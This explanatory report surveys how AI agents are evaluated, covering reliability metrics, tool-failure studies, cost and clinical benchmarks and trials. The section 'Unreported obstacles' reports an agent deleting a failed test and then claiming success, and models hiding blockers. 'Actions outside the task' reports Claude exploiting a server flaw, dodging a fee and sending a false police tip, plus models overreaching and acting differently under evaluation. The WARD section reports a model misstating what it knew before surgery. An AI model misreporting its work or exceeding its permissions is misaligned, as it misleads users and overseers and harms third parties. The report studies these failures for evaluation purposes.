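| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
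| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |

More accurate agents were generally more reliable, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 across all 15 agents. But the gain in reliability is hard to compare with the gain in accuracy. Robustness had little room to grow because it was already close to its maximum. Predictability partly measures accuracy, since an agent that reports full confidence after every task gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. Consistency matters most for an agent that must work every time, and it rose about as little as robustness despite having more room to grow.

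Predictability could still help the retailer if the agent were less confident about the refunds it got wrong, because employees could then check only the doubtful ones. The tracker's most accurate agent, which solved 80% of tasks, would be little use for this. When one of its successes was compared with one of its failures, it was more confident about the success only 54% of the time, and random confidence would give 50%. An agent can have this problem even if its confidence matches its success rate. If it reports 80% confidence after every task and passes 80% of them, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't show which refunds to check.

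The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare but severe harm. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Recent models broke the rules less often, according to an LLM judge. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and it did not observe any agent in deployment.

### When tools fail

The most accurate agents in Princeton's results kept 95% to 100% of their accuracy when tools failed, and 84% to 95% when a model reworded the requests. The first result suggests that failing tools are a minor problem, but a clinical study found much larger losses. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, made tools fail during public clinical tasks in a simulated electronic health record (EHR), the digital system that holds a patient's notes, results and orders. They introduced six kinds of failure:

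- The EHR rejects a search term that used to work and requires another.
- A request returns a temporary error.
- A lookup returns an out-of-date result.
- The results include another patient's data.
- A preliminary result conflicts with the final one.
- A request to change the record times out, and the agent can't tell whether the change went through.

A run succeeded only if the answer was correct, the record contained every required change, and the agent had made no forbidden changes. The researchers tested eight small models that anyone can download, one of them in two modes. Each model failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of its runs with faults on tasks it had solved without them. A few of these runs might have failed even without faults, because a task was included after a single fault-free success, but the settings left little randomness.

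Both studies can be right. Rabanser and colleagues mostly tested much stronger models, and the faults in their tests, such as timeouts and login errors, are usually obvious. When a tool returns another patient's blood test, the output looks like an ordinary result. An agent that handles obvious faults well may still miss this kind.

Retrying a request after a timeout can cause a second error. In 60 runs, the EHR had created the order but returned a message that left the outcome unknown. When the scaffold simply retried such requests, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on produced 51 duplicate orders, compared with five without automatic retries. A refund agent that retried in the same way could pay a customer twice. If it never retried, some customers would get nothing, so it needs to check whether the first payment went through before trying again.

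MedGuard, the safeguard Zhan and colleagues built, does this by comparing the record before and after a request. It also checks that results belong to the right patient and are final. On tasks the models could solve when there were no faults, it raised success under faults by 14 to 47 percentage points, and it prevented every duplicate in the 60 runs for all the models. Adding a checklist to the instructions worked less well. It raised one model's success rate under faults from 49.0% to 59.9% but slightly lowered two others', while MedGuard brought all three above 70%.

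MedGuard also caused new failures. In one set of tasks, it cut the forbidden changes made by Qwen3.5-9B from 12 to zero, but successful runs fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general one, so the agent kept sending invalid requests and never made the required changes. Counting only forbidden changes would have hidden the drop in successful runs. MedGuard also failed in all 60 runs for each of four models when a new record took a moment to appear, which can happen in real systems. Nobody used these agents in patient care.

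### What a pass costs

A pass rate doesn't show how much an agent costs to run. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. These are OpenAI's own figures, but a cost difference that large would matter far more to most buyers than half a point.

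Whether the more expensive agent is worth its price depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose model B costs the retailer 10 cents per request and model A costs 20, and A succeeds six percentage points more often in deployment. Over 100 requests, the retailer pays an extra $10 to avoid six failures, so A is worth the money if a failure costs more than about $1.67. If A succeeds only one point more often, it is worth the money only if a failure costs more than $10.

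Costs also vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues found large differences between runs, especially on GAIA, in the number of tokens, the pieces of text developers usually charge for. Whether costs rise or fall can also depend on whether they are measured in tokens or tool calls. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, MedGuard reduced token use by 18% to 37% but increased the number of tool calls, so a hospital that pays for each call might not save anything.

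### Unreported obstacles

An agent can also finish most of a task and conceal the part it couldn't do. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of software tests. It deleted one it had failed to convert, acknowledged this in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests. An evaluator that ran the remaining tests could easily have passed the work.

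OpenAI found a related problem when it tested its own models in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the name "blocker deception".

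OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. A company that puts the same model in its own scaffold won't have those instructions unless it writes similar ones. Without them, the retailer's agent could promise that the refund is on its way instead of reporting that the payment service is down, which an employee could act on.

### Actions outside the task

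Some agents take unauthorized actions to complete a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Anthropic found most of these cases in a transcript review that it began in July. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server, and it got data from a state agency without paying the fee. It also sent a police department a made-up tip through an online form. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

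An evaluator that checks only the final answer, as MCP-Atlas's does, would pass an agent that found the right figure by avoiding a fee. To catch this, somebody has to read the trajectory or write a check for each forbidden action. Such reviews may not produce a rate. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs with incidents. A buyer therefore can't use the report to estimate how often Claude would take such actions at work.

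Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring detects this behaviour. This protects other people's websites but makes the tests less like the work many agents do.

Developers can test for overreach directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks that gave them an incentive to go beyond an authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't prove that the behaviour never occurs. For example, zero cases in 100 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

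Models may also behave differently, and not always better, when they recognize a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the evaluation's correct purpose and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one.

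## How clinical benchmarks test agents

Clinical benchmarks began with exam questions, and some now let an agent read a patient's record and order drugs. A hospital choosing an agent has the same three questions as the retailer, but they are harder to answer in medicine because a wrong action can injure someone and experts often disagree about which action is right.

### Exam questions and graded conversations

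MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question contains all the facts about the patient, so the model never has to search a record or ask for anything. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) described such tests as saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Some of those high scores may come from the format. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models did much worse when "none of the above" replaced a familiar answer option.

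OpenAI's HealthBench tests what a model writes to a person. According to Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by physicians, or about ten per conversation. The model writes the next reply, and an LLM judge decides which criteria the reply meets. Some criteria add points and others subtract them. Gumus uses the same kind of score for a different benchmark and gives the formula as

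$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{points earned} - \text{penalties})}{\text{all positive points available}}$$

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever. The criteria and points here are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent medical assessment | +10 | yes |
| Lists warning signs to watch for | +4 | no |
| Uses plain language | +2 | yes |
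| Suggests an adult dose of paracetamol | −8 | yes |

The reply scores (10 + 2 − 8)/16 = 25% despite the dangerous dose, and would have scored 75% without it. Physicians decide how many points to deduct for a dangerous sentence. An average score over thousands of conversations doesn't show whether an agent's replies are all slightly incomplete or mostly excellent and occasionally dangerous.

HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other. Its macro-F1, which measures agreement from 0 to 1 and weights met and unmet criteria equally, was 0.709. This is reassuring about the judge, but it also means physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion that other physicians wrote.

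Small faults in a rubric can greatly affect a benchmark's results. Gumus uses rubrics to grade agents that search the medical literature and summarize the evidence on a treatment. In an early check, the judge penalized empty answers as refusals on 14 of 30 questions, so Gumus reworded the refusal penalty. Two judges later agreed on 94% of criteria when agents could search freely, but switching judges still changed the agents' ranking, mainly because of one four-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source. Gumus drafted the rubrics alone, and physicians are still reviewing them.

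### Questioning a simulated patient

A doctor usually has to find out the facts that an exam question supplies. In AgentClinic, a language model plays the patient, and the agent asks questions and requests tests before giving a diagnosis. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin et al., 2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy in these conversations could fall to a tenth of its level on written cases. That figure comes from an older generation of models, but a drop this large shows that exam scores can be a poor guide to how an agent performs in a consultation.

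AgentClinic's patient mostly answers questions, but real patients also ask them. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated patient a list of questions, worries and disclosures, with a condition that triggers each one. In one case, a patient recovering from kidney cancer surgery asks whether postponing a scan could delay the detection of a recurrence. If the agent proposes more frequent scans, the patient starts to worry about radiation. The agent has to settle on a sensible plan, answer both concerns and record the orders and follow-up.

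The benchmark has 996 cases. The 579 public ones come from medical journals and teaching materials, and the other 417 are real online consultations in China. For the journal cases, the team took the medical facts from the published report and adapted the patient's behaviour from a similar real consultation. The simulated patient is told to treat most missing information as unknown, so it does not automatically answer "no" when asked about a symptom the report never mentions.

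LLM judges and programs grade three parts of each consultation:

- **Clinical decisions:** the diagnosis, tests, treatment, referral and follow-up must be acceptable.
- **Consultation quality:** the agent must address every concern and make no seriously misleading medical statement.
- **Tool use:** the agent must make the right calls, and its records must match the conversation.

The best configuration passed all three parts in 23.4% of the public cases. It didn't necessarily give bad medical advice in the other 76.6%, because failing any one part fails the case. An agent that passed each part 60% of the time would pass all three only 22% of the time if the results were independent. In the tool-use part, a single call that returns an error fails the consultation, even if the agent corrects it immediately. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8 Max were among the leaders on clinical decisions but failed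 many consultations on tool use. A clinic that writes its own tools might care more about the clinical decision results than the tool-use results.

Models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions, but also made more medical errors in conversation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues caution that the questions may not have caused the errors, because models that wrote longer replies also had more chances to make them. They used the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to play every patient. This keeps the comparison between agents even, but a different simulated patient might have changed the scores, as in customer service. The agents also never see the results of the tests they order, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would revise their conclusions.

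### Working in a health record

Doctors do much of their work in the electronic health record (EHR). Most commercial EHR systems support Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard format for exchanging health data. FHIR divides a record into "resources" of fixed types, such as Observation for a blood test result, Condition for a diagnosis and MedicationRequest for a prescription. Software reads resources with a GET request and creates them with a POST request. An agent that works with a FHIR test server could therefore connect to a real hospital's system with fairly few changes.

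*FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests only whether agents can read patient records. It has 2,931 questions from clinicians about records in the FHIR format, including some for which the record holds no relevant result. MedAgentBench also tests whether agents can place orders. Two physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which use the records of 100 Stanford patients. Those records contain about 785,000 entries in total.

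One type of task tells the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and order a replacement dose if it is low. The instructions include the date, the codes for the test and the drug, and a dosing rule: 10 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts) by mouth for every 0.1 mEq/L below the threshold. With a threshold of 3.5 and invented results, a successful run could go like this:

1. The agent sends a GET request for the patient's potassium results. The server returns 3.9 from two days ago and 3.2 from this morning.
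2. The agent picks the most recent result, 3.2, which is 0.3 below the threshold.
3. It works out the dose: three steps of 0.1, at 10 mEq each, make 30 mEq.
4. It writes a POST request for a MedicationRequest with the patient's number, the drug code, the dose of 30 mEq and the oral route.
5. It ends the task.

A program then checks the order's contents against rules the researchers wrote for this type of task. The agent fails if it orders 20 mEq, places the order for the wrong patient, makes an invalid request, or takes more than eight rounds. If this morning's result had been 3.8, the agent should have ordered nothing.

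Jiang and colleagues' software doesn't write the agent's order to the record. It checks only that the request is readable and then reports success to the agent, because the server takes about 90 seconds to start and they wanted to avoid resetting it after every task. A real system might reject the same order. Zhan and colleagues did check the final record when they built on these tasks and made tools fail.

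The dosing rule also leaves out many medical considerations, including kidney function. Potassium can be dangerous for patients with kidney failure because their bodies can't clear it. An agent that held back the order to ask a doctor about the patient's kidneys would presumably fail the task.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score in early 2025, at 69.7%. It scored 85.3% on tasks that required retrieving information and 54.0% on tasks that required taking action. Gemini 1.5 Pro came fourth overall with 62.0%, but had the best score on action tasks, at 71.3%. The overall ranking would therefore have misled a hospital that wanted an agent to place orders.

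A second version of the benchmark has a different scaffold. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes its new system prompt, calculation tools, and memory, which adds an instruction after each failure. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. An agent with this memory may do better partly because it has learned the benchmark's ten kinds of task.

### Longer tasks with real orders

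MedAgentBench tasks take only a few steps. Liu and colleagues built PhysicianBench from 100 real cases in which a family doctor sent a written question to a specialist, who read the patient's record and replied. An agent needs an average of 27 tool calls to complete each case. The server carries out the agent's orders, and the evaluator then checks the record.

Each task has several checkpoints, and there are 670 across all tasks. For a patient with an irregular heartbeat, the agent may have to calculate a standard stroke-risk score. To check it, a program calculates the score from the diagnoses in the patient's record, a language model finds the agent's score in its written answer, and the evaluator compares the two. Another program can check that a prescription has the right drug, dose and frequency. A language model also grades the agent's reasoning and notes. The checkpoints show where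 an agent went wrong, and failures were spread across finding data, reasoning and acting.

GPT-5.5 did best in May 2026, completing 46% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, Claude Opus 4.7 29%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, 19%. With 100 tasks, GPT-5.5's lead is probably real, but the three-point gap between the Claude models could easily be due to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

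### Right answers from poor investigations

CliniCARE-Bench, released by Scale AI in August 2026, tests whether an agent can review a record after the event, as a hospital auditor would. It has 25 scenarios with 30 patients each, 750 cases in all. The agent must answer "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" and cite its evidence.

In one scenario, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The main sign is that creatinine, a waste product the kidneys remove from the blood, rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5 times its usual level. If a patient's usual level is 1.0 and it reaches 1.1 a day after the scan and 1.4 the next morning, still within 48 hours, the answer is "yes". If the record contains only the 1.1, the answer is "lack of data", because the level may have peaked later. If the patient is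 on long-term dialysis, the thresholds don't apply and the answer is "medically ambiguous".

An agent could also answer "yes" to the first case just because the patient's administrative codes include kidney injury. The answer would be right, but the agent would not have established that the injury followed the scan. Chatrath and colleagues had clinicians list such prohibited shortcuts for each scenario and used an LLM judge to look for them in the agent's report and trajectory. They then counted the answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts.

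| System | Correct answers | Correct, with no prohibited shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% |

Each of the 16 systems lost between 4.8 and 14.8 points, and their ranking changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was within four points of the leader on correct answers, but it reached about one in five of those answers by a shortcut. Shortcuts matter to a hospital because one that works on these patients may fail on others, and because an auditor has to be able to defend the conclusion.

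The choice of judge affects the second column more than the first. When five models graded the same trajectories, they disagreed noticeably on 16% of the criteria, although the overall scores they gave were similar. The judge alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference, but it might explain GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5.

In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection. The right answer was "lack of data", but 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite answer. Seven of them answered that there was no infection, and one of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reported 100% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol identified that the test was missing but still answered "no". The other three systems gave the right answer but got no credit for any of the required steps, so they may have reached it by luck.

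### Knowing when to defer

Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system defers too rarely. The systems gave a definite answer in 21% to 55% of the cases that called for deferral, but deferred in only 7% to 17% of the cases that had one.

The published percentages imply that 150 cases called for deferral and 600 did not. Claude Opus 5 gave a definite answer in 48 of the 150 and deferred in 63 of the 600, so it deferred about 165 times in all, slightly more often than it should have. Its main problem was deferring on the wrong cases. Telling it to be more cautious would send more cases to doctors, but not necessarily the ones that need them. MiniMax M3, by contrast, deferred too little, giving a definite answer in 83 of the 150.

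Rerunning the agent would not reliably reveal these mistakes. In a smaller test of five systems with three attempts per case, each system gave the same wrong answer all three times on 14% to 21% of cases.

### Evidence found but not acted on

WARD, a benchmark from November 2026, tests models on decisions a ward doctor has to make as results come in, rather than on auditing a finished record. It follows 40 patients through 95 hospital stays and stops at 240 points where a decision was due. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models received only the information available at each point and had to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's condition and propose the next actions.

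Scores are in F1, which combines the share of a model's items that are correct with the share of the reference items it found. The median across 12 models was 48% for picking out evidence, 18% for the patient's condition and 12% for next actions. Even when a model picked out a piece of evidence, it missed 74% to 91% of the conclusions about the patient and the critical actions linked to that evidence. For example, it might list a worrying scan as relevant but not propose the biopsy that should follow.

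Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model picks evidence from a list of labelled items but has to write the actions in its own words, and a partial match gets no credit. For example, if the reference answer is to continue chemotherapy after checking blood counts, kidneys, liver and symptoms, a model that mentions only the blood counts scores zero. Three physicians who did 50 of the same checkpoints also scored low.

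| Average F1 on the same 50 checkpoints | Models | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Linking evidence to conclusions and actions | 12% | 22% |
| Patient's condition | 15% | 28% |
| Next actions | 16% | 35% |

The physicians did about twice as well, so the models' weakness is real. But the last row doesn't mean that physicians choose the wrong treatment two-thirds of the time in practice, and the models' 16% calls for the same caution. The physician comparison doesn't cover the 74% to 91% figure, so it is unclear how often a doctor would miss the same links under these rules.

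In a second part of the benchmark, four models managed ten of the patients from start to finish, with up to 40 actions each. Only 11% of their actions moved the case forward along the recorded course of treatment. About half were valid actions for which the record had no result. The simulator can only replay what happened to the real patient, so it can't return a result for a test the real doctors never ordered, even a sensible one.

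Other failures were clearly the model's fault. GPT-5.6 Terra performed cancer surgery before it had seen the biopsy result. It then read the result and reported that cancer had been confirmed before the surgery.

The models also ranked differently on the two parts. On these ten patients, GPT-5.6 Terra was best at proposing next actions at fixed points, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on all four main measures when the models had to manage the whole case. Two senior clinicians rated Sol's work 4.4 out of 7 on average and Terra's 2.8. Nine of the ten were breast surgery patients, so the result may not hold in other specialties.

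### A few hospitals and many opinions

Many of these benchmarks use the same records, so their results are not fully independent evidence. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench both use records from Stanford. FHIR-AgentBench and CliniCARE-Bench use MIMIC-IV, a database from a single academic medical centre, and WARD uses one institution's records. An agent that does well on two benchmarks with the same source may have adapted to one hospital's way of naming tests and writing notes. Jiang and colleagues point out that hospitals differ even in which version of a drug they prefer, so their tasks supply local codes and rules. A hospital that left out these details would be giving its agent a harder task than the benchmark does.

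The answer keys also depend on whom the designers asked. In CliniCARE-Bench, two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of the answers. Three AI systems set most of the key by majority vote. The key matched a clinician's answer in all 46 sampled cases where the three systems agreed, but in only 18 of the 24 where they split two to one. If that rate holds for all 183 split cases, a clinician would disagree with the key on about 46 of them, or 6% of the benchmark, which is much larger than the half-point gap between the top two systems.

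The true figure could be higher, because the clinicians read the AI systems' reports instead of searching the records themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked first, but it was also one of the three voters and the main judge of the investigations. Its votes may have helped it a little, though Gemini 3.1 Pro also voted and ranked seventh.

A hospital choosing a system for one particular use cannot rely on the overall ranking alone. Fourteen of the 16 systems came first or tied for first on at least one scenario. Much of this is chance, because each scenario has only 30 cases, and a score of 70% on 30 cases has a standard error of about eight points. The results are therefore too noisy to identify the best system for kidney injury, but they also don't justify assuming that the overall winner is the best one for that use.

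### Missing and late information

*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can calculate medical scores from raw records. Its answer key follows widely used public code, which counts an organ with no data as healthy when it calculates a common score for organ failure. But a test result can also be missing because a doctor thought the test unnecessary, the patient refused, or the result is still on its way. An agent that flagged the missing data could lose marks for being more careful. *M4Bench* states that its scores measure agreement with this code, not clinical correctness.

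The same code also uses diagnoses recorded at discharge to estimate some patients' usual creatinine level. That is fine for research on past patients, but an agent on a ward would not have those diagnoses yet. WARD handles timing better by recording both when something happened and when doctors could see it. If a surgeon takes a biopsy on Monday and the laboratory reports on Thursday, the model doesn't get the result until Thursday.

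### Unequal harm and an unnatural mix of cases

Most benchmarks count every failure equally. In the potassium task, an order for 20 mEq instead of 30 fails, and so does an order for 300, which could kill the patient. Some designers take harm into account. HealthBench has penalties, and WARD separately reports what share of the critical actions each model proposed. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed 29%. A hospital could similarly have its own doctors grade how serious each failure is.

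Designers also choose cases that are useful for testing, so the mix of cases rarely resembles a hospital's. Chatrath and colleagues balanced theirs so that easy negatives would not dominate the score, and they warn against treating the result as a natural mix. WARD sought patients whose care involved many decisions, and many of TeleMedBench's cases come from journals that publish unusual cases.

The mix of patients can greatly change how likely an alert is to be correct. Suppose an agent reviews records and alerts a doctor when it judges that a patient needs action. It flags 90% of the patients who need action (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 patients.

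| | Half need action | 2% need action |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need action | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 450 | 18 |
| False alerts | 50 | 98 |
| Missed patients | 50 | 2 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 90% | 16% |

The agent is equally accurate in both columns, with 900 of 1,000 patients classified correctly. But on the ward where 2% need action, doctors would find that five alerts in six are false. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *t* and a share *p* of patients who need action,

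$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-t)(1-p)}$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) need action and the agent flags all of them. For 90% of its alerts to be right, it could raise only two false alerts among the other 980 patients, which requires a specificity of 99.8%. A benchmark with a few hundred negative cases is too small to confirm that. Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the mix of patients, since those on an ordinary ward may be easier or harder to judge than those in the test.

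A balanced benchmark can also hide a difference between two agents. Suppose agent H has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, and agent J has the reverse. Both score 90% on a benchmark where half the cases need action. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 need action, H finds 19 and raises 147 false alerts, while J finds 17 and raises 49. A hospital might choose H if a missed patient is likely to die, or J if its doctors would start ignoring H's alerts because nearly nine in ten are false.

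## What happened when clinical systems met patients and clinicians

Clinical benchmarks compare a model's work with an answer key, a rubric or an old record. A few studies have also tested language models with the public, clinicians or patients. Nearly all of these studies tested chat or advice tools, which leave decisions to a person, rather than agents that place orders. They are still the closest evidence on how a model's clinical test results compare with what happens when people use it.

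### Chatbots and the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

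Each participant read up to two of ten invented scenarios. For each one, they chose what care to seek, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any condition on that list counted as a correct answer.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
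|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing care, which people got right 43% of the time overall.

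All three models date from 2024, and the participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened or in pain.

### Where the conversations broke down

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. One reason is that participants left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

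Even when the models named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. The scoring may account for some of the gap between people and models, because a longer list is more likely to include a correct condition.

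Small differences in wording also changed the advice participants got. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. They took 236 licensing-exam questions from MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with the success rate of the people who used it. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

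The exam scores also largely did not show which scenarios people would find hard. Some of this may be noise, since only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about brain haemorrhage.

The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, overstating real people's success by at least 26 percentage points, and chose the right care 57.3% of the time. The overstatement was larger than the error from simulated customers in the customer-service studies.

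Across scenarios, a ten-point rise in simulated patients' accuracy at choosing care was associated with a rise of only two to three points among people. This is weaker evidence against simulation than it seems, because in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong. If people's success rates ranged from 20% to 60% and simulated patients' from 0% to 100%, a ten-point rise in simulation would correspond to four points among people even if both ranked the scenarios identically. For naming conditions, however, simulated patients' accuracy had no relationship to people's.

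The study tested only three models, so neither comparison shows whether a benchmark ranks models correctly. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when tested alone and most often in conversation, but the differences between models in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Clinicians are better placed than the public to judge medical advice. At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, they also get advice without asking for it, from AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o and is part of Penda's electronic health record system. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

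AI Consult gives advice inside a live electronic health record but can't prescribe or order anything itself. Whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. In one case, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

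*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The error rates below are calculated from the published effects for March and April, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

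| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. The random assignment and blind rating are strengths, but the physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

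The estimated benefit was larger when language models rated the same kinds of errors. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. On most measures the study reports in detail, GPT-4.1's ratings agreed with those of individual physicians at least as well as the physicians' ratings agreed with each other, but a company that relied on GPT-4.1 alone would have reported a much larger improvement.

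The physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care could be due to better documentation. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

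### A trial that followed the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues from Kenya and the UK then tested almost the same tool in a randomized trial that measured a patient outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial.

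The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. If patients at such clinics were more likely to have a treatment failure anyway, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Even the adjusted result could be due to chance, since it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

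The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The control group may also have learned from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, and some control clinicians had probably used the tool until then. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool made fewer mistakes over time, even before it warned them.

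The trial did confirm that the tool improves notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes higher in the AI group. But the trial found no clear change in whether patients with a fever got appropriate antibiotics, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Average spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

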